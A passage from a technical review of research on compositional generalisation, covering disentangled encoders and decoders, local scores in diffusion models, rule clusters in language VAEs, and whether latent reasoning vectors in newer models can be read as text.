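On dSprites and Shapes3D, the encoders still misplaced the unseen combinations, shifting their latent vectors towards regions already occupied by training images. The reconstructions usually had the right position or colour but the wrong shape. An encoder trained directly to predict the true factor values made similar errors, as did one trained on incomplete data to work with a frozen decoder that had learned from the full data set. Since the earlier decoder had failed with perfect inputs, the encoder and decoder can each fail independently.

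The models correctly produced unseen pairings of floor colour and wall colour in Shapes3D, and of object shape and background colour in MPI3D. Each of these factors determines its own set of pixels. Shape and position, however, affect the same pixels, because whether a pixel is white depends on both. Montero and colleagues call such factors interactive. A model can handle non-interactive factors by learning a separate mapping for each, but with interactive factors it must also learn how they combine. Two more specialised models, one with discrete latent variables for factors such as shape, failed on interactive factors as well.

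### How far the test lies from the training data

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between training and test combinations with an index c, the minimum number of relevant factors that a test image shares with its closest training image. Suppose the factors are size, shape and colour, and small blue cubes are missing. If small red cubes, large blue cubes and small blue spheres are all in the training set, c is 2. If the training set also lacks every small cube, every blue cube and every small blue object, the closest training image shares only one factor, and c is 1.

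The distinction matters for judging disentanglement because a model that stores shape and size as a single inseparable feature can still succeed at c = 2, where the training data includes small cubes in other colours. At c = 1, the training data includes no such examples.

The team trained more than 5,000 classifiers, rather than generative models, to predict labelled factors from images in six data sets. Nearly all were perfect on combinations seen in training, and none performed well on new factor values (c = 0). On dSprites and Shapes3D, most achieved close to 100 per cent accuracy when c was at least 2 but performed poorly when it was 1. The amount of training data was the same throughout, so the drop reflects the distance between training and test images.

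Architecture made a large difference. The table gives the share of test images for which each of three versions of the ResNet-18 network predicted every label correctly.

| Data set | One shared network | Separate first layer for each label | Separate network for each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (puzzle images) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
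| CLEVR (scenes of simple objects) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

In the middle version, errors in predicting colour do not change the first layer used for shape. This version adds 6 to 16 per cent to the number of parameters, compared with 300 to 600 per cent for fully separate networks. Even with fully separate networks, about 29 per cent of the MPI3D images received at least one wrong label. The shape network can still rely on colour if colour helps it on the training set.

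### Drawing a bump from perfect coordinates

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a task simple enough to show how a decoder fails. The decoder receives two coordinates, x and y, and must draw a grey image with one soft spot (a Gaussian "bump") at that position. The training positions form a square frame around the edge of the image, leaving out a large region in the middle. Every value of x and every value of y appears in training, but many pairs do not.

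The input is disentangled by construction, because separate units represent x and y. Liang and colleagues tried several encodings, including one with a unit for every possible value and one with a single graded unit per coordinate. The convolutional decoder largely failed in the middle region with every encoding. It did better near the region's edge, where a bump partly overlaps ones from training. Further inside, it produced several bumps at once. Fully connected decoders behaved similarly.

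The extra bumps lay in line with the requested position, either horizontally or vertically. Liang and colleagues explain this as a superposition of training images. They compared the outputs with an idealised measure of similarity between two requests:

K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ

κₓ is 1 if the two requests have the same x and 0 otherwise, and κᵧ does the same for y. K is therefore 1 if the requests share x *or* y. Correct composition requires a match in x *and* y.

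Suppose the training images show a bump at every position in a 5 by 5 grid except the centre. Eight of these positions share a row or column with the centre. A decoder that averages their images draws a cross of eight faint bumps, with a gap in the middle where the bump should be. The trained networks gave more weight to the nearest of these positions, so they drew fewer bumps, but the pattern of similarities among their outputs agreed with K. The coordinates had thus affected the decoder's output separately, but the decoder combined them incorrectly.

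### Measuring separation layer by layer

To find out what happens to the coordinates inside the decoder, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's activations respond to small changes in x and y. The Jacobian J has two columns, one for each coordinate, and their products form a 2 by 2 matrix:

g = JᵀJ

The entries gₓₓ and gᵧᵧ are the squared lengths of the two responses, and gₓᵧ measures their overlap. The factorisation score is:

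1 − |gₓᵧ| / (|gₓₓ| + |gᵧᵧ|)

If changing x moves the activations along (1, 0) and changing y moves them along (0, 1), the overlap is zero and the score is 1. If y instead moves them along (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6 and the score is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7. The lowest possible score is 0.5, when both coordinates have the same effect. The score measures only whether the two responses are orthogonal, so the sum-and-difference code would also score 1, even though its coordinates don't each have their own axis.

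A second measure, √det g, gives the amount by which a layer stretches or squeezes the coordinate plane at each point. It is 1 in the first example and 0.8 in the second.

The factorisation score and the accuracy of a linear probe in recovering x and y both fell gradually with depth. The drop was sharper in shallow networks that received only two graded units, perhaps because they had to expand two numbers into a whole image in a few steps. The stretching became very uneven, especially in the withheld region.

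Moving a round bump sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in orthogonal ways, so a decoder that drew every bump correctly would score 1 at its output. The images therefore do not make this loss unavoidable. Liang and colleagues suggest that the gap in the training data leads the network to warp the coordinates. These measurements alone do not prove that the warping causes the failure, since both could result from the network memorising its examples.

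### Making the decoder compose

Liang and colleagues found two changes that restored composition. The first was to the architecture. Each value of x and each value of y received its own grid of numbers, the same size as the image, and the rest of the network worked from these grids. A grid W can be written as a weighted sum of simple patterns, each the product of a column vector v and a row vector u:

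W = Σₙ λₙ · vₙ · uₙᵀ

One penalty favoured grids dominated by a few patterns, and another favoured vectors whose entries vary little. With both, the grid for x = 14 became a vertical stripe at that position, and the decoder could draw bumps in the missing region. It could do so even when that region was in a corner of the image, where the network had to extend a pattern instead of filling a hole.

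The first penalty alone barely helped, probably because a stripe with a gap in it is still a single pattern: a profile across the stripe multiplied by a profile along it. The network could therefore keep this penalty low while memorizing only the positions in its training set. The second penalty discourages such gaps. Alone, it improved the unseen images considerably but made the familiar ones worse. Using both penalties gave the best results on unseen positions while keeping the error on familiar ones low.

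For the second change, Liang and colleagues kept the architecture and added images of complete vertical and horizontal stripes to the training data, each specifying only one coordinate. Given an unseen pair of coordinates, a network trained only on stripes drew both stripes, forming a plus sign. When the training data also included some bumps from outside the missing region, the network drew a single bump where the stripes cross. Its early layers contained stripe-like patterns, and later layers turned them into bumps.

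Training on stripes and bumps together also required much less data than training on bumps alone. For an image N pixels wide, about 2N stripes and 7N bumps were enough for the model to place at least 90 per cent of the bumps correctly. With bumps alone, the number of training images required grew roughly as N³.

Besides showing the network each coordinate separately, the stripes pass through the missing region, so they also train it to darken pixels there, which it did not learn from the bumps near the edge. The architectural change is cleaner evidence because it worked without such images. In both cases, the network represented each coordinate as a pattern in image space before combining the two, and giving it the coordinates as abstract numbers was not enough.

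Diffusion models can have related problems. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, Liang, Liu and Fiete (2024) trained one on bumps with ten times finer spacing in x than in y. The model usually placed bumps more accurately in y, although the extra data should have improved x if it had learned the coordinates separately. The quality of its internal representation of one coordinate also rose and fell with that of the other. By the end of training on suitable data, the model's activations formed an orderly two-dimensional sheet, from which both coordinates were easy to decode. Such a sheet is therefore compatible with learning x and y jointly.

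### Local conditional scores

For diffusion models, Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, identified a property of the score that produces composition. The setting is a model that receives several conditions at once, such as a list of places where objects should appear. A local conditional score is one whose value at each pixel depends on only some of the pixels and some of the conditions. For pixel i, it is:

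sᵢ(x | c) = ∂ log p(x_N | c_L) / ∂xᵢ

N is the set of pixels that matter for pixel i, and L is the set of conditions that matter. Both sets can change with the noise level. The pixels in N are often neighbours, but the definition does not require this.

The second concept describes the images instead of the score. A distribution is a conditional projective composition if each condition j controls its own set of pixels Mⱼ, no two sets overlap, and the sets vary independently:

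p(x | c₁, …, c_K) = p(x_rest | no condition) · p(x_M₁ | c₁) · … · p(x_M_K | c_K)

Suppose one lamp lights only the left half of a wall and another lights only the right half. The distribution of pictures with both lamps on is the product of a distribution for the left half and one for the right. A model that has learned each half separately can therefore generate pictures with both lamps on, even if its training data included none.

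Bradley proved that the two properties are equivalent when N is the set Mⱼ that contains pixel i and L contains only condition j. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the distribution. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the derivative with respect to a pixel in the left half then removes every term for the right half. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so the argument holds at every noise level.

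Conversely, suppose the score in the left half does not depend on the pixels in the right half. Then the mixed second derivatives of the log probability are zero, so the log probability is a sum of two functions, one for each half. The probability is therefore a product of two factors. Each factor depends only on its own condition because each part of the score does.

Real scenes meet these conditions only approximately, because objects overlap or cast shadows on each other. Bradley also proved that small departures from the product form cause limited error, and that the departures shrink as noise increases. A model could therefore determine the number and positions of objects early in denoising, when the approximation is good, and add shadows and edges in later steps.

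The equivalence does not predict whether a network will learn such a score, so this has to be measured. A network trained on pictures with one to three objects could match its training data even if every condition influenced every pixel.

### More objects than in training

Bradley tested this on CLEVR, computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects. Each model had to place objects at given positions and was tested on requests for more objects than any training image contained. All the standard models had the same U-Net and differed only in their labels. The first received a grid marking every object in the scene. The second received the same kind of grid with only one randomly chosen object marked. The third received a list of all the coordinates in random order.

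The table gives the largest number of objects each model could handle. The criterion was lenient, requiring a model to produce the requested number in at least half of its images and to fall short by no more than two in at least 90 per cent.

| Objects in training images | All marked on grid | One marked on grid | List of all positions | One marked on grid, local | List of all positions, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
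| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | not tested |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | not tested |

Of the models trained on one to three objects, only the first standard model went beyond those numbers. When asked for seven objects, it drew exactly seven in 79 per cent of images. The second model's result of 2 overstates its performance, because it had learned to add unmarked objects and the automatic count included objects in the wrong places.

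Bradley then measured how much each condition influenced each requested position, by removing one condition at a time and recording the change in the network's prediction. With four requested positions, a condition's own position would receive 100 per cent of its influence in a perfectly local model and 25 per cent in a model where every condition affected all positions equally. At high noise levels, the influence was strongly local in the first model but not in the other two. The second model did have locality between pixels, so pixel locality alone was not enough. Across a wider set of models and stages of training, those with more local conditions also generalised to larger numbers of additional objects.

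This is only a correlation, so Bradley built versions of the two failing models that could not break the rule. These versions divide the image into a 16 by 16 grid of cells. To denoise a cell, the network receives only the 5 by 5 patch of cells around it, the conditions inside that patch, and the patch's position in the image. Both models then reached 9 objects with the same training images and type of labels. When Bradley enlarged the first local model's patches until they covered the whole image, it could no longer draw additional objects. The improvement therefore came from restricting what each part of the score could depend on, not from cutting the image into patches in itself.

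The results behind the figure of 9 include some errors. When asked for nine objects, the local model with one marked object drew exactly nine in 34 per cent of images and ten in another 31 per cent. The local version of the list model drew nine or more in only 43 per cent, slightly below the stated threshold, and often misplaced objects even with familiar numbers of objects. It still did much better than a standard model, which hardly ever drew more than three.

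When every training image contained one object, the standard model always drew exactly one, even when asked for none. The rule "draw one object somewhere" fitted the training data perfectly. The local model drew up to five objects. It could not learn the rule because no patch contained enough information to count the objects in the scene.

### Text-to-image models

The words in a text prompt rarely correspond to separate sets of pixels. "Watercolour", for example, affects the whole picture, so the product form cannot hold for pixels, but it might hold after a suitable transformation into features. Bradley's equivalence carries over to such a feature space, but learning is harder there because noise added to pixels does not stay independent after the transformation. The network would need a different transformation at each noise level.

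A small experiment suggests that a model can sometimes draw more objects than it saw together in training. A CLEVR model conditioned on colours instead of positions was trained on up to five objects and asked to draw seven. The standard was lower here, and only 16 of 64 images had all seven colours right.

Bradley also examined SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model. For a prompt that requested a dog, a horse and a cat in a row from left to right, the influence between pixels was fairly local, particularly at low noise. The influence of the words was not local, since removing "dog" changed the prediction in much the same way on both sides of the picture. SDXL rarely put all three animals in the requested positions.

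Bradley compared the average changes that 24 prompts made to activations inside the network. If two concepts occupied separate parts of a feature space, as the theory requires, these changes would be orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of zero. The similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 between categories, such as animals and art styles, and 0.41 to 0.47 within a category. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6, compared with 1.42 for pixels and 1.31 for the compressed latent grid.

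This is weak evidence for separate parts. The similarities between categories are well above zero, and the lower end of the range for features is no better than the ratio for pixels, where the words had no local effect. Orthogonality would also be necessary but not sufficient. Bradley calls the SDXL results only suggestive.

SDXL's training data are not public, so nobody can tell which prompts are new to it. Bradley therefore searched the captions of 50 million Flickr images used to train another model. The search found a cat eating sushi but no cow jumping over a candlestick. The model trained on those images still produced some plausible pictures of the cow scene. Large models can thus compose at least some unseen combinations, although the experiment does not establish that separated features are the reason.

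### Factors that interact

Bradley's theory and the bump experiment cover different problems. In the CLEVR tests, each condition is a complete position, and the training set contains objects at all kinds of positions, so only the number of objects is new. Because each object mainly affects its own pixels, the decoder can treat the conditions separately. In the bump task, the position itself is a new combination of x and y. Every pixel's brightness depends on both coordinates, so the pixels cannot be divided into one set for x and another for y.

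Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, address interacting factors with a network layer that keeps the name of each factor attached to its value. They represent an object as a sum of products of role vectors r, such as "colour", and filler vectors f, such as "red":

O = r₁f₁ᵀ + r₂f₂ᵀ + …

The role vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, so multiplying O by the vector for "colour" returns only the filler for colour. The layer uses this operation to find an object with a given property, extract another of its properties, transform it and attach it to a new role. The test task was to replace one factor of an object with that of another object. When red squares were missing from training, the layer had a lower error on them than a single layer of ordinary attention or a small residual network.

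The advantage remained when the factors interacted, but the interactions were much simpler than those in images. In one version, the researchers added a component equal to the sum of size and position. In another, they added a fixed linear mixture of shape and colour. The network received the factors directly and did not have to produce images. The experiment shows that a suitable operation on separated codes can help with unseen combinations, but not that it can solve the problem Montero and colleagues found with shape and position.

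How far separation helps therefore depends on what the decoder does with it. When factors affect different parts of the output, a separated code can support new combinations if each part of the output depends only on its own factor. Training does not guarantee this, as the failing CLEVR models show, but the architecture can enforce it. When factors affect the same part of the output, the decoder also needs a general rule for combining them. For the bump, the rule is multiplication. The brightness pattern at pixel (u, v) is

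exp(−(u − x)²/2σ²) · exp(−(v − y)²/2σ²)

which is a vertical stripe multiplied by a horizontal one. A decoder that has learned to multiply stripes can use any pair of coordinates. One that has learned a separate picture for each pair has nothing to draw on for the missing pairs except pictures of other positions, even if its input separates x and y perfectly.

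## Latent spaces trained to separate reasoning rules

In the bump experiment, the latent vector supplied the coordinates and the decoder had to learn the rule for combining them. Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs*, tried to encode the rule itself in the latent vector. They trained a variational autoencoder for text whose latent vector is meant to represent the step from premises to a conclusion, such as differentiation, and found that the vectors for different rules formed separate clusters. Zhang's clusters of sentences by semantic role concerned the sentences' content, whereas a rule is an operation on content. A cluster for a rule therefore matters mainly if the model uses it to carry out the operation.

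### Three tasks, two encoders and a small decoder

| Task | Rules | Examples | Sample rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical derivation | 7 | 28,000 | Differentiation | log(s/W), with variable s | 1/s |
| Syllogisms | 26 | About 5,000 | AA1 | All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. | All apples are fruits. |
| Explanatory inference | 8 | About 5,000 | Argument substitution | A scar on the knee is a kind of scar. A scar is an acquired characteristic. | A scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic. |

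(These counts come from the paper's summary of its data. Its main text mentions 24 syllogism patterns and ten types of explanatory inference.)

Each example consists of the rule's name π, the premises x and the conclusion c. For a new problem, the system retrieves 12 solved examples of the same rule with BM25, a standard keyword search method. A BERT encoder, the posterior encoder, turns each example into a 32-dimensional latent vector, and the system averages the 12 vectors. A second BERT encoder, the prior encoder, receives only the new problem's premises and rule name. A linear classifier then predicts the rule from the prior encoder's latent vector. The decoder, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, writes the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues retrained all of its half a billion parameters.

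Training maximises

E_q[log p(π, x, c|z)] − β · max(λ, KL(q(z|π, x, c) ‖ p(z|π, x))) + w · log p(π|z)

The last term is the classifier's log probability for the correct rule, and w is its weight. β rises from 0 to 1 in repeated cycles. Because of the threshold λ, reducing the KL divergence below a set amount does not improve the training objective, which helps keep the latent vector informative.

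Here the prior depends on the rule's name and the premises, so the KL term penalises only information in the latent vector beyond these, whereas in an ordinary variational autoencoder it penalises all information in the vector. Storing the rule's name therefore adds no KL penalty, and it lowers the classifier loss.

### Injecting the latent vector into the decoder

In each attention layer of a language model, every token (roughly, a word) has a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The match between one token's query and the other tokens' keys determines a set of weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. With Q, K and V for the matrices of queries, keys and values, and d for their dimension, the three methods of injection were:

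| Method | Output of the attention layer |
|---|---|
| Key and value addition | softmax(Q(K + z)ᵀ/√d)(V + z) |
| Memory | softmax(Q[z; K]ᵀ/√d)[z; V] |
| Query addition | softmax((Q + z)Kᵀ/√d)V |

If two earlier tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the current query is (1, 1), both tokens get a weight of 0.5. Adding z = (2, 0) to the query makes it (3, 1) and changes the weights to 0.80 and 0.20. Adding the same z to both keys raises both scores equally, so the weights do not change. Key and value addition, taken literally, therefore just adds z to the layer's output. The memory method makes z available as an extra token, which the decoder can give a low weight. Query addition only changes how much each part of the decoder's own text counts in the average, without adding new content. Query addition gave the best results overall, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it helps the decoder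 retrieve what it has stored.

### From gradients to rule subspaces

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the clusters, based on the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how training on one example changes a network's output for another. Let f be the encoder's output, treated for simplicity as a single number, and let ∇f be its gradient with respect to the network's weights. A small training step of size η on an example x′ changes the output for another example x by about

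−η · e · ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for x′. The kernel is the product ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). If the gradient is (1, 0) for a differentiation problem and (0, 1) for an integration problem, the product is zero, and a small step on one problem leaves the output for the other almost unchanged.

The argument first treats training as regression with this kernel. The theorem behind this step is about infinitely wide networks, a condition that Zhang states in the later thesis but the 2025 paper omits. The regression formula also has the conclusions as its targets, whereas the encoder outputs latent vectors.

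Since the rule's name is part of the input, each rule gets its own kernel and its own space of functions. But different kernels can overlap a great deal, so the argument holds only if the gradients for different rules are nearly orthogonal. Zhang and colleagues assume this rather than derive it. They expect it to hold under "idealised training", where each rule's data are distinct enough and the network has enough capacity.

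Orthogonal gradients do not show that the rules occupy separate regions of the latent space, although the paper infers this from them. Consider an encoder that outputs w₁x for differentiation and w₂x for integration. Its gradients with respect to the weights, (x, 0) and (0, x′), are always orthogonal, but if w₁ and w₂ are equal, both rules produce the same latent value for the same input. Conversely, an encoder that outputs wx for one rule and wx + 100 for the other separates them easily for moderate x, although its gradients all lie along the same line.

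In the last layer of the posterior encoder, most gradients for different rules were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarity near zero, when the classifier weight was 1.0. At a weight of 0.1, more pairs of rules had high similarity. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal, so the contrast between the two settings is more informative than the near-zero values themselves. The contrast shows that supervision reduces the overlap between rules during training. Orthogonal gradients also mean that training on one rule does not help the model learn another, which is not obviously good for a model that should combine rules.

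Zhang and colleagues found that the decoder's feed-forward layers preserved the separation of rules better than its attention layers. They based this finding on the average similarity of gradients within each rule, but separation also depends on the similarity between rules, which this average doesn't measure.

### Clear clusters, lower accuracy

In PCA plots of the latent vectors, the rules formed distinct clusters at a classifier weight of 1.0 but no visible clusters at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that without strong supervision the network relies on memorised combinations of words instead of learning rules. If they are right, the models with clearer clusters should also reason better.

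The table gives accuracy for derivations and syllogisms, and BLEU for explanatory inference. BLEU measures how many word sequences the output shares with the reference answer. "No trainable prior" means the system lacks the second encoder, and so apparently the rule classifier attached to it.

| Injection | Training | Derivations | Derivations, new variables | Syllogisms | Explanatory inference (BLEU) |
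|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Decoder alone | 0.380 | 0.019 | 0.70 | 0.657 |
| Key and value addition | No trainable prior | 0.529 | 0.020 | 0.34 | 0.613 |
| Key and value addition | Weight 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.019 | 0.09 | 0.262 |
| Key and value addition | Weight 1.0 | 0.213 | 0.016 | 0.00 | 0.205 |
| Memory | No trainable prior | 0.419 | 0.020 | 0.33 | 0.631 |
| Memory | Weight 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.019 | 0.85 | 0.599 |
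| Memory | Weight 1.0 | 0.230 | 0.019 | 0.00 | 0.602 |
| Query addition | No trainable prior | 0.389 | 0.020 | 0.92 | 0.645 |
| Query addition | Weight 0.5 | 0.664 | 0.019 | 0.86 | 0.622 |
| Query addition | Weight 1.0 | 0.506 | 0.021 | 0.33 | 0.612 |

Raising the classifier weight from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on derivations and syllogisms with every injection method. With query addition, syllogism accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.33, less than half of what the decoder achieved without any latent vector. This may be because a strong classifier term pulls all the vectors for a rule together and removes problem-specific details that the decoder needs.

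The plots compare weights of 1.0 and 0.1, but the table has no results for 0.1, so it is unclear whether the model whose clusters vanished reasoned any worse. The best syllogism score came from a model with no trainable prior. All the syllogism scores are whole hundredths, which suggests a test set of about 100 questions. With a set that small, the difference between 0.92 and 0.86 could easily be chance, though the difference between 0.86 and 0.33 could not. For explanatory inference, the decoder alone scored higher than every version with a latent vector.

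The column for new variables is the strongest evidence against the idea that the model has learned rules. These problems use different symbols from the training set. The derivative of log(s/W) with respect to s is 1/s whatever letter stands for s, so changing the letter should make little difference to a model that has learned the rule. Accuracy was about 0.02 in every version, including the one that scored 0.66 on familiar variables. If the new symbols never occurred in training, this tests extrapolation rather than composition, but it still shows that whatever the model learned was tied to particular symbols.

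Zhang and colleagues define a reasoning rule as a memorised input–output pattern and state that they do not investigate how rules generalise or combine, so their claim is narrower than the phrase "disentangled reasoning" suggests. They attribute this limit partly to decoders that generate one token at a time, and they plan to study diffusion language models next.

### The name in the input

Both encoders receive the rule's name as text. An encoder could produce perfect clusters by mapping "differentiation" to one point and "integration" to another, without using the premises or conclusions. The classifier would then be perfectly accurate, even if someone had shuffled the names before training so that "differentiation" appeared as often beside integrals as beside derivatives. The clusters therefore don't show that an encoder has learned what any rule does.

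The retrieval step also uses the name, because it takes all 12 examples from the new problem's rule. Averaging their vectors then tightens the clusters. If the vectors scattered independently around a common centre, their average would scatter about 3.5 times less than a single vector.

The disappearance of the clusters at weight 0.1 is equally hard to interpret. The rule's name was still in the input, and a probe might have decoded it from the latent vectors, because a PCA plot can hide a feature that varies less than others. The change in the plots shows that the classifier term, as intended, determines whether the rule dominates the latent space.

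Some evidence suggests that the latent vector supplies more than the rule's name. In the versions without a trainable prior, choosing the examples by keyword search instead of at random raised accuracy on derivations from 0.06 to 0.53 with key and value addition, and from 0.30 to 0.39 with query addition. The decoder evidently benefits from examples that resemble the problem. But the random examples came from the whole collection, so many probably illustrated a different rule. A comparison with random examples of the same rule would show whether the benefit comes from the rule or from the similar wording. Placing the same examples in the decoder's prompt gave an accuracy of only 0.06, but this comparison is of limited use because the decoder tended to keep writing examples after the answer, and Zhang and colleagues did not remove them before scoring.

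The decoder apparently also receives the rule's name as text, since the paper describes one input format for all its models. If so, it could choose the rule from the text and use the latent vector for something else, or not at all.

In the thesis, Zhang directly changed the inference type named in the prompt to T5, an encoder-decoder language model used here without a latent bottleneck. Given the premises "blacktop is made of asphalt concrete" and "asphalt has a smooth surface", the model wrote that blacktop has a smooth surface when the prompt named property inheritance, and that asphalt and blacktop have the same surface when it named conjunction. Over the whole test set, GPT-4o judged that 67 per cent of the conclusions were consistent with the premises and 63 per cent matched the requested inference type. The output therefore depends on the named type at least much of the time. Because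 the experiment changed the text and not an internal vector, it does not show that a cluster in a latent space has the same effect.

### Experiments that would decide the matter

The most direct test is to exchange the rule while keeping the problem. The derivative of cos(s) is −sin(s), and its integral is sin(s), up to a constant, so the answer reveals which rule the decoder applied. An experimenter could remove the rule's name from the decoder's prompt, encode the problem as a differentiation problem, and replace its latent vector z with

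z − m_diff + m_int

where m_diff and m_int are the centres of the two clusters. (The latent space has no separate block for the rule, so a plain swap of coordinates is impossible.) If the decoder then wrote sin(s), the position of the cluster would have determined the operation. If it still wrote −sin(s), the decoder must have taken the rule from elsewhere. Moving z by the same distance in a random direction would show whether any large change has the same effect.

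If the name were left in the prompt, the same exchange would make the text and the latent vector conflict, and the answer would show which one the decoder follows. These tests require no new training.

Training the encoders without the rule's name would show whether they can recognise a rule from the premises and conclusions alone, provided that the clusters also appear for held-out problems. Withholding all problems that combine one rule with one kind of expression, such as integrals of logarithms, would test composition, as long as the training data still contained other integrals and other operations on logarithms.

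### Decoding latent thoughts into text

Newer systems use latent vectors for several steps of reasoning instead of one. *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a variational autoencoder with latent diffusion. Its encoder turns each sentence of a written solution into a block of latent vectors, usually four, and a frozen language model decodes the block back into the sentence. A second language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B in the mathematical experiments, receives a question and generates such blocks one after another. It starts each block from noise, refines it by flow matching, and writes the answer after the last block.

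LaDiR answered an average of 43.5 per cent of questions correctly across seven mathematical benchmarks, with one attempt per question, compared with 41.3 per cent for the same language model after ordinary training on written solutions. Kang and colleagues also present the system as more interpretable than other kinds of latent reasoning because its blocks decode into text. Their evidence is a few examples. In one, about a man who sells DVDs to eight customers, four blocks decode into four sentences that add up the sales correctly.

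However, to save time, the reasoning model writes the answer directly from the question and the latent blocks, without using the decoded text. A separate network translates the blocks into sentences, so the answer may depend on something that the sentences omit. In one example about gold and silver coins, the second block decodes to a muddled statement that the number of silver coins is x + 30 gold coins, but the later blocks and the answer are correct.

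Noise added during training makes omissions more likely. Kang and colleagues added strong random noise to the latent vectors while training the autoencoder, so that the decoder would produce the same sentence for a whole neighbourhood of vectors. This made the latent space smoother and raised accuracy, but it also allows two blocks to decode to the same sentence and still differ in ways that affect the answer. The KL term has little influence because its weight was only 0.00001, and nothing in the training encourages a separate coordinate or direction for each feature.

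There is better evidence that the answers depend on the blocks in some way. The number of denoising steps can affect the answer only through the blocks, and raising it from 5 to 10 increased average accuracy by 11.7 percentage points. In a second stage of training, the model generates its own blocks, and training adjusts them to reduce the error in the answer. Without this stage, average accuracy was only 27.9 per cent. Neither result shows that the answer depends on the content of the decoded sentences. An experimenter could test this by editing a block so that it decodes to a different intermediate number and checking whether the answer changes to match.

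Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, is a simpler case because Kang and colleagues switched off the separate answer, so the decoded text is the solution. Decoding the block at successive steps shows how the solution develops. In one case, an early version contained the equation 43 + 8 = 51, which is correct arithmetic but uses an 8 that was not among the given numbers. By the middle of denoising, the model had replaced it with 43 + 9 = 52.

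### Latent vectors that hold information without being used

Zhu, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoLatent*, tested separately whether latent vectors are well organised and whether a model's answers depend on them. Their system answers questions about three-dimensional scenes from a single photograph. It first generates latent vectors for the positions of objects, the directions between them and the scene's overall geometry. Training compares each kind of vector with known or estimated geometric values.

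GeoAnchor, an earlier system, had eight vectors for overall geometry, but its training objective allowed all eight to become copies of one another. Zhu and colleagues used an objective that matches the component shared by all the target features once and trains the vectors to represent what remains. This raised the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions among the vectors, from 1.00 to 3.87. The better-separated vectors hardly affected the final scores. Averaged over three benchmarks, the complete system scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 62.3 per cent with the old objective and 62.4 per cent with no geometry vectors.

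To test whether the model used the latent vectors, the researchers blocked the answer text's access to them. Training had three stages. In the first, the text could draw on both the photograph and the latent vectors. In the bottleneck stage, it could not draw on the photograph directly, so visual information had to pass through the latent vectors. The recovery stage restored direct access to the photograph. The table shows accuracy on 128 questions about direction and the average error when a small decoder predicts object positions from the latent vectors. The position errors seem to come from a separate run of the same design.

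| Stage | Error in decoded position | Accuracy | Accuracy with latent vectors blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.35 m | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Bottleneck | 0.37 m | 89.1% | 25.8% |
| Recovery | 0.34 m | 82.0% | 81.3% |

The positions were about equally decodable at every stage, but blocking the latent vectors lowered accuracy by 63 percentage points in the bottleneck stage and by only one question out of 128 in each of the others. This is unusually clear evidence that a feature can be decodable, and even trained to be decodable, while the answers barely depend on it.

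In the bottleneck stage, blocking only the position vectors lowered accuracy by 36 points, and blocking only the direction vectors lowered it by 3 points. Blocking only the geometry vectors did not lower accuracy at all, even though the new objective had separated them very successfully. These questions were about direction, so the geometry vectors might matter for other questions.

The final model can still use the latent vectors when it can't access the photograph directly. When Zhu and colleagues cut the direct connection, the model scored 52.2 per cent on SPAR-Bench, one of the three benchmarks. When they also blocked the latent vectors, it scored 46.9 per cent. A model trained without the bottleneck stage scored about 45.5 per cent in both cases. The bottleneck stage therefore made the latent vectors usable, but the model mostly doesn't rely on them in normal operation.

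### Latent vectors built from words

DiffusionGemma, a language model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, writes by diffusion. It starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises all of them over as many as 48 steps. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied what passes from one step to the next. Besides the current tokens, each position on the canvas passes on a vector:

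s = Σ p(token) · embedding(token)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Each token has a fixed embedding, and p is the probability the model currently gives that token at that position. The vector could in principle carry information that no reader of the text would find.

To measure this risk, they calculated the opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no interpretable state. The depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, a comparable model that writes one token at a time, if the vectors count as uninterpretable, but only 1.1 times if they count as interpretable.

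The choice between these figures depends on an intervention. At every step and position, Engels and colleagues kept the probabilities of only the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. Keeping the top eight tokens, or those with a probability above 0.03, was enough to preserve performance on mathematics, science and programming tests, so on average the model's performance does not depend on anything else in the vectors. This is stronger evidence than decoded examples because the intervention removes the information missing from the readable description and tests whether the results change.

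At every step, more than 85 per cent of the tokens above the 0.03 threshold could be explained by the final text, meaning that they matched, or were close in meaning to, a token within ten positions. This criterion is generous, since "close in meaning" covered each token's 50 nearest neighbours, so about 1,000 different tokens could count as a match at any position. With the top eight tokens instead, many more were unexplained late in the process, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are arbitrary.

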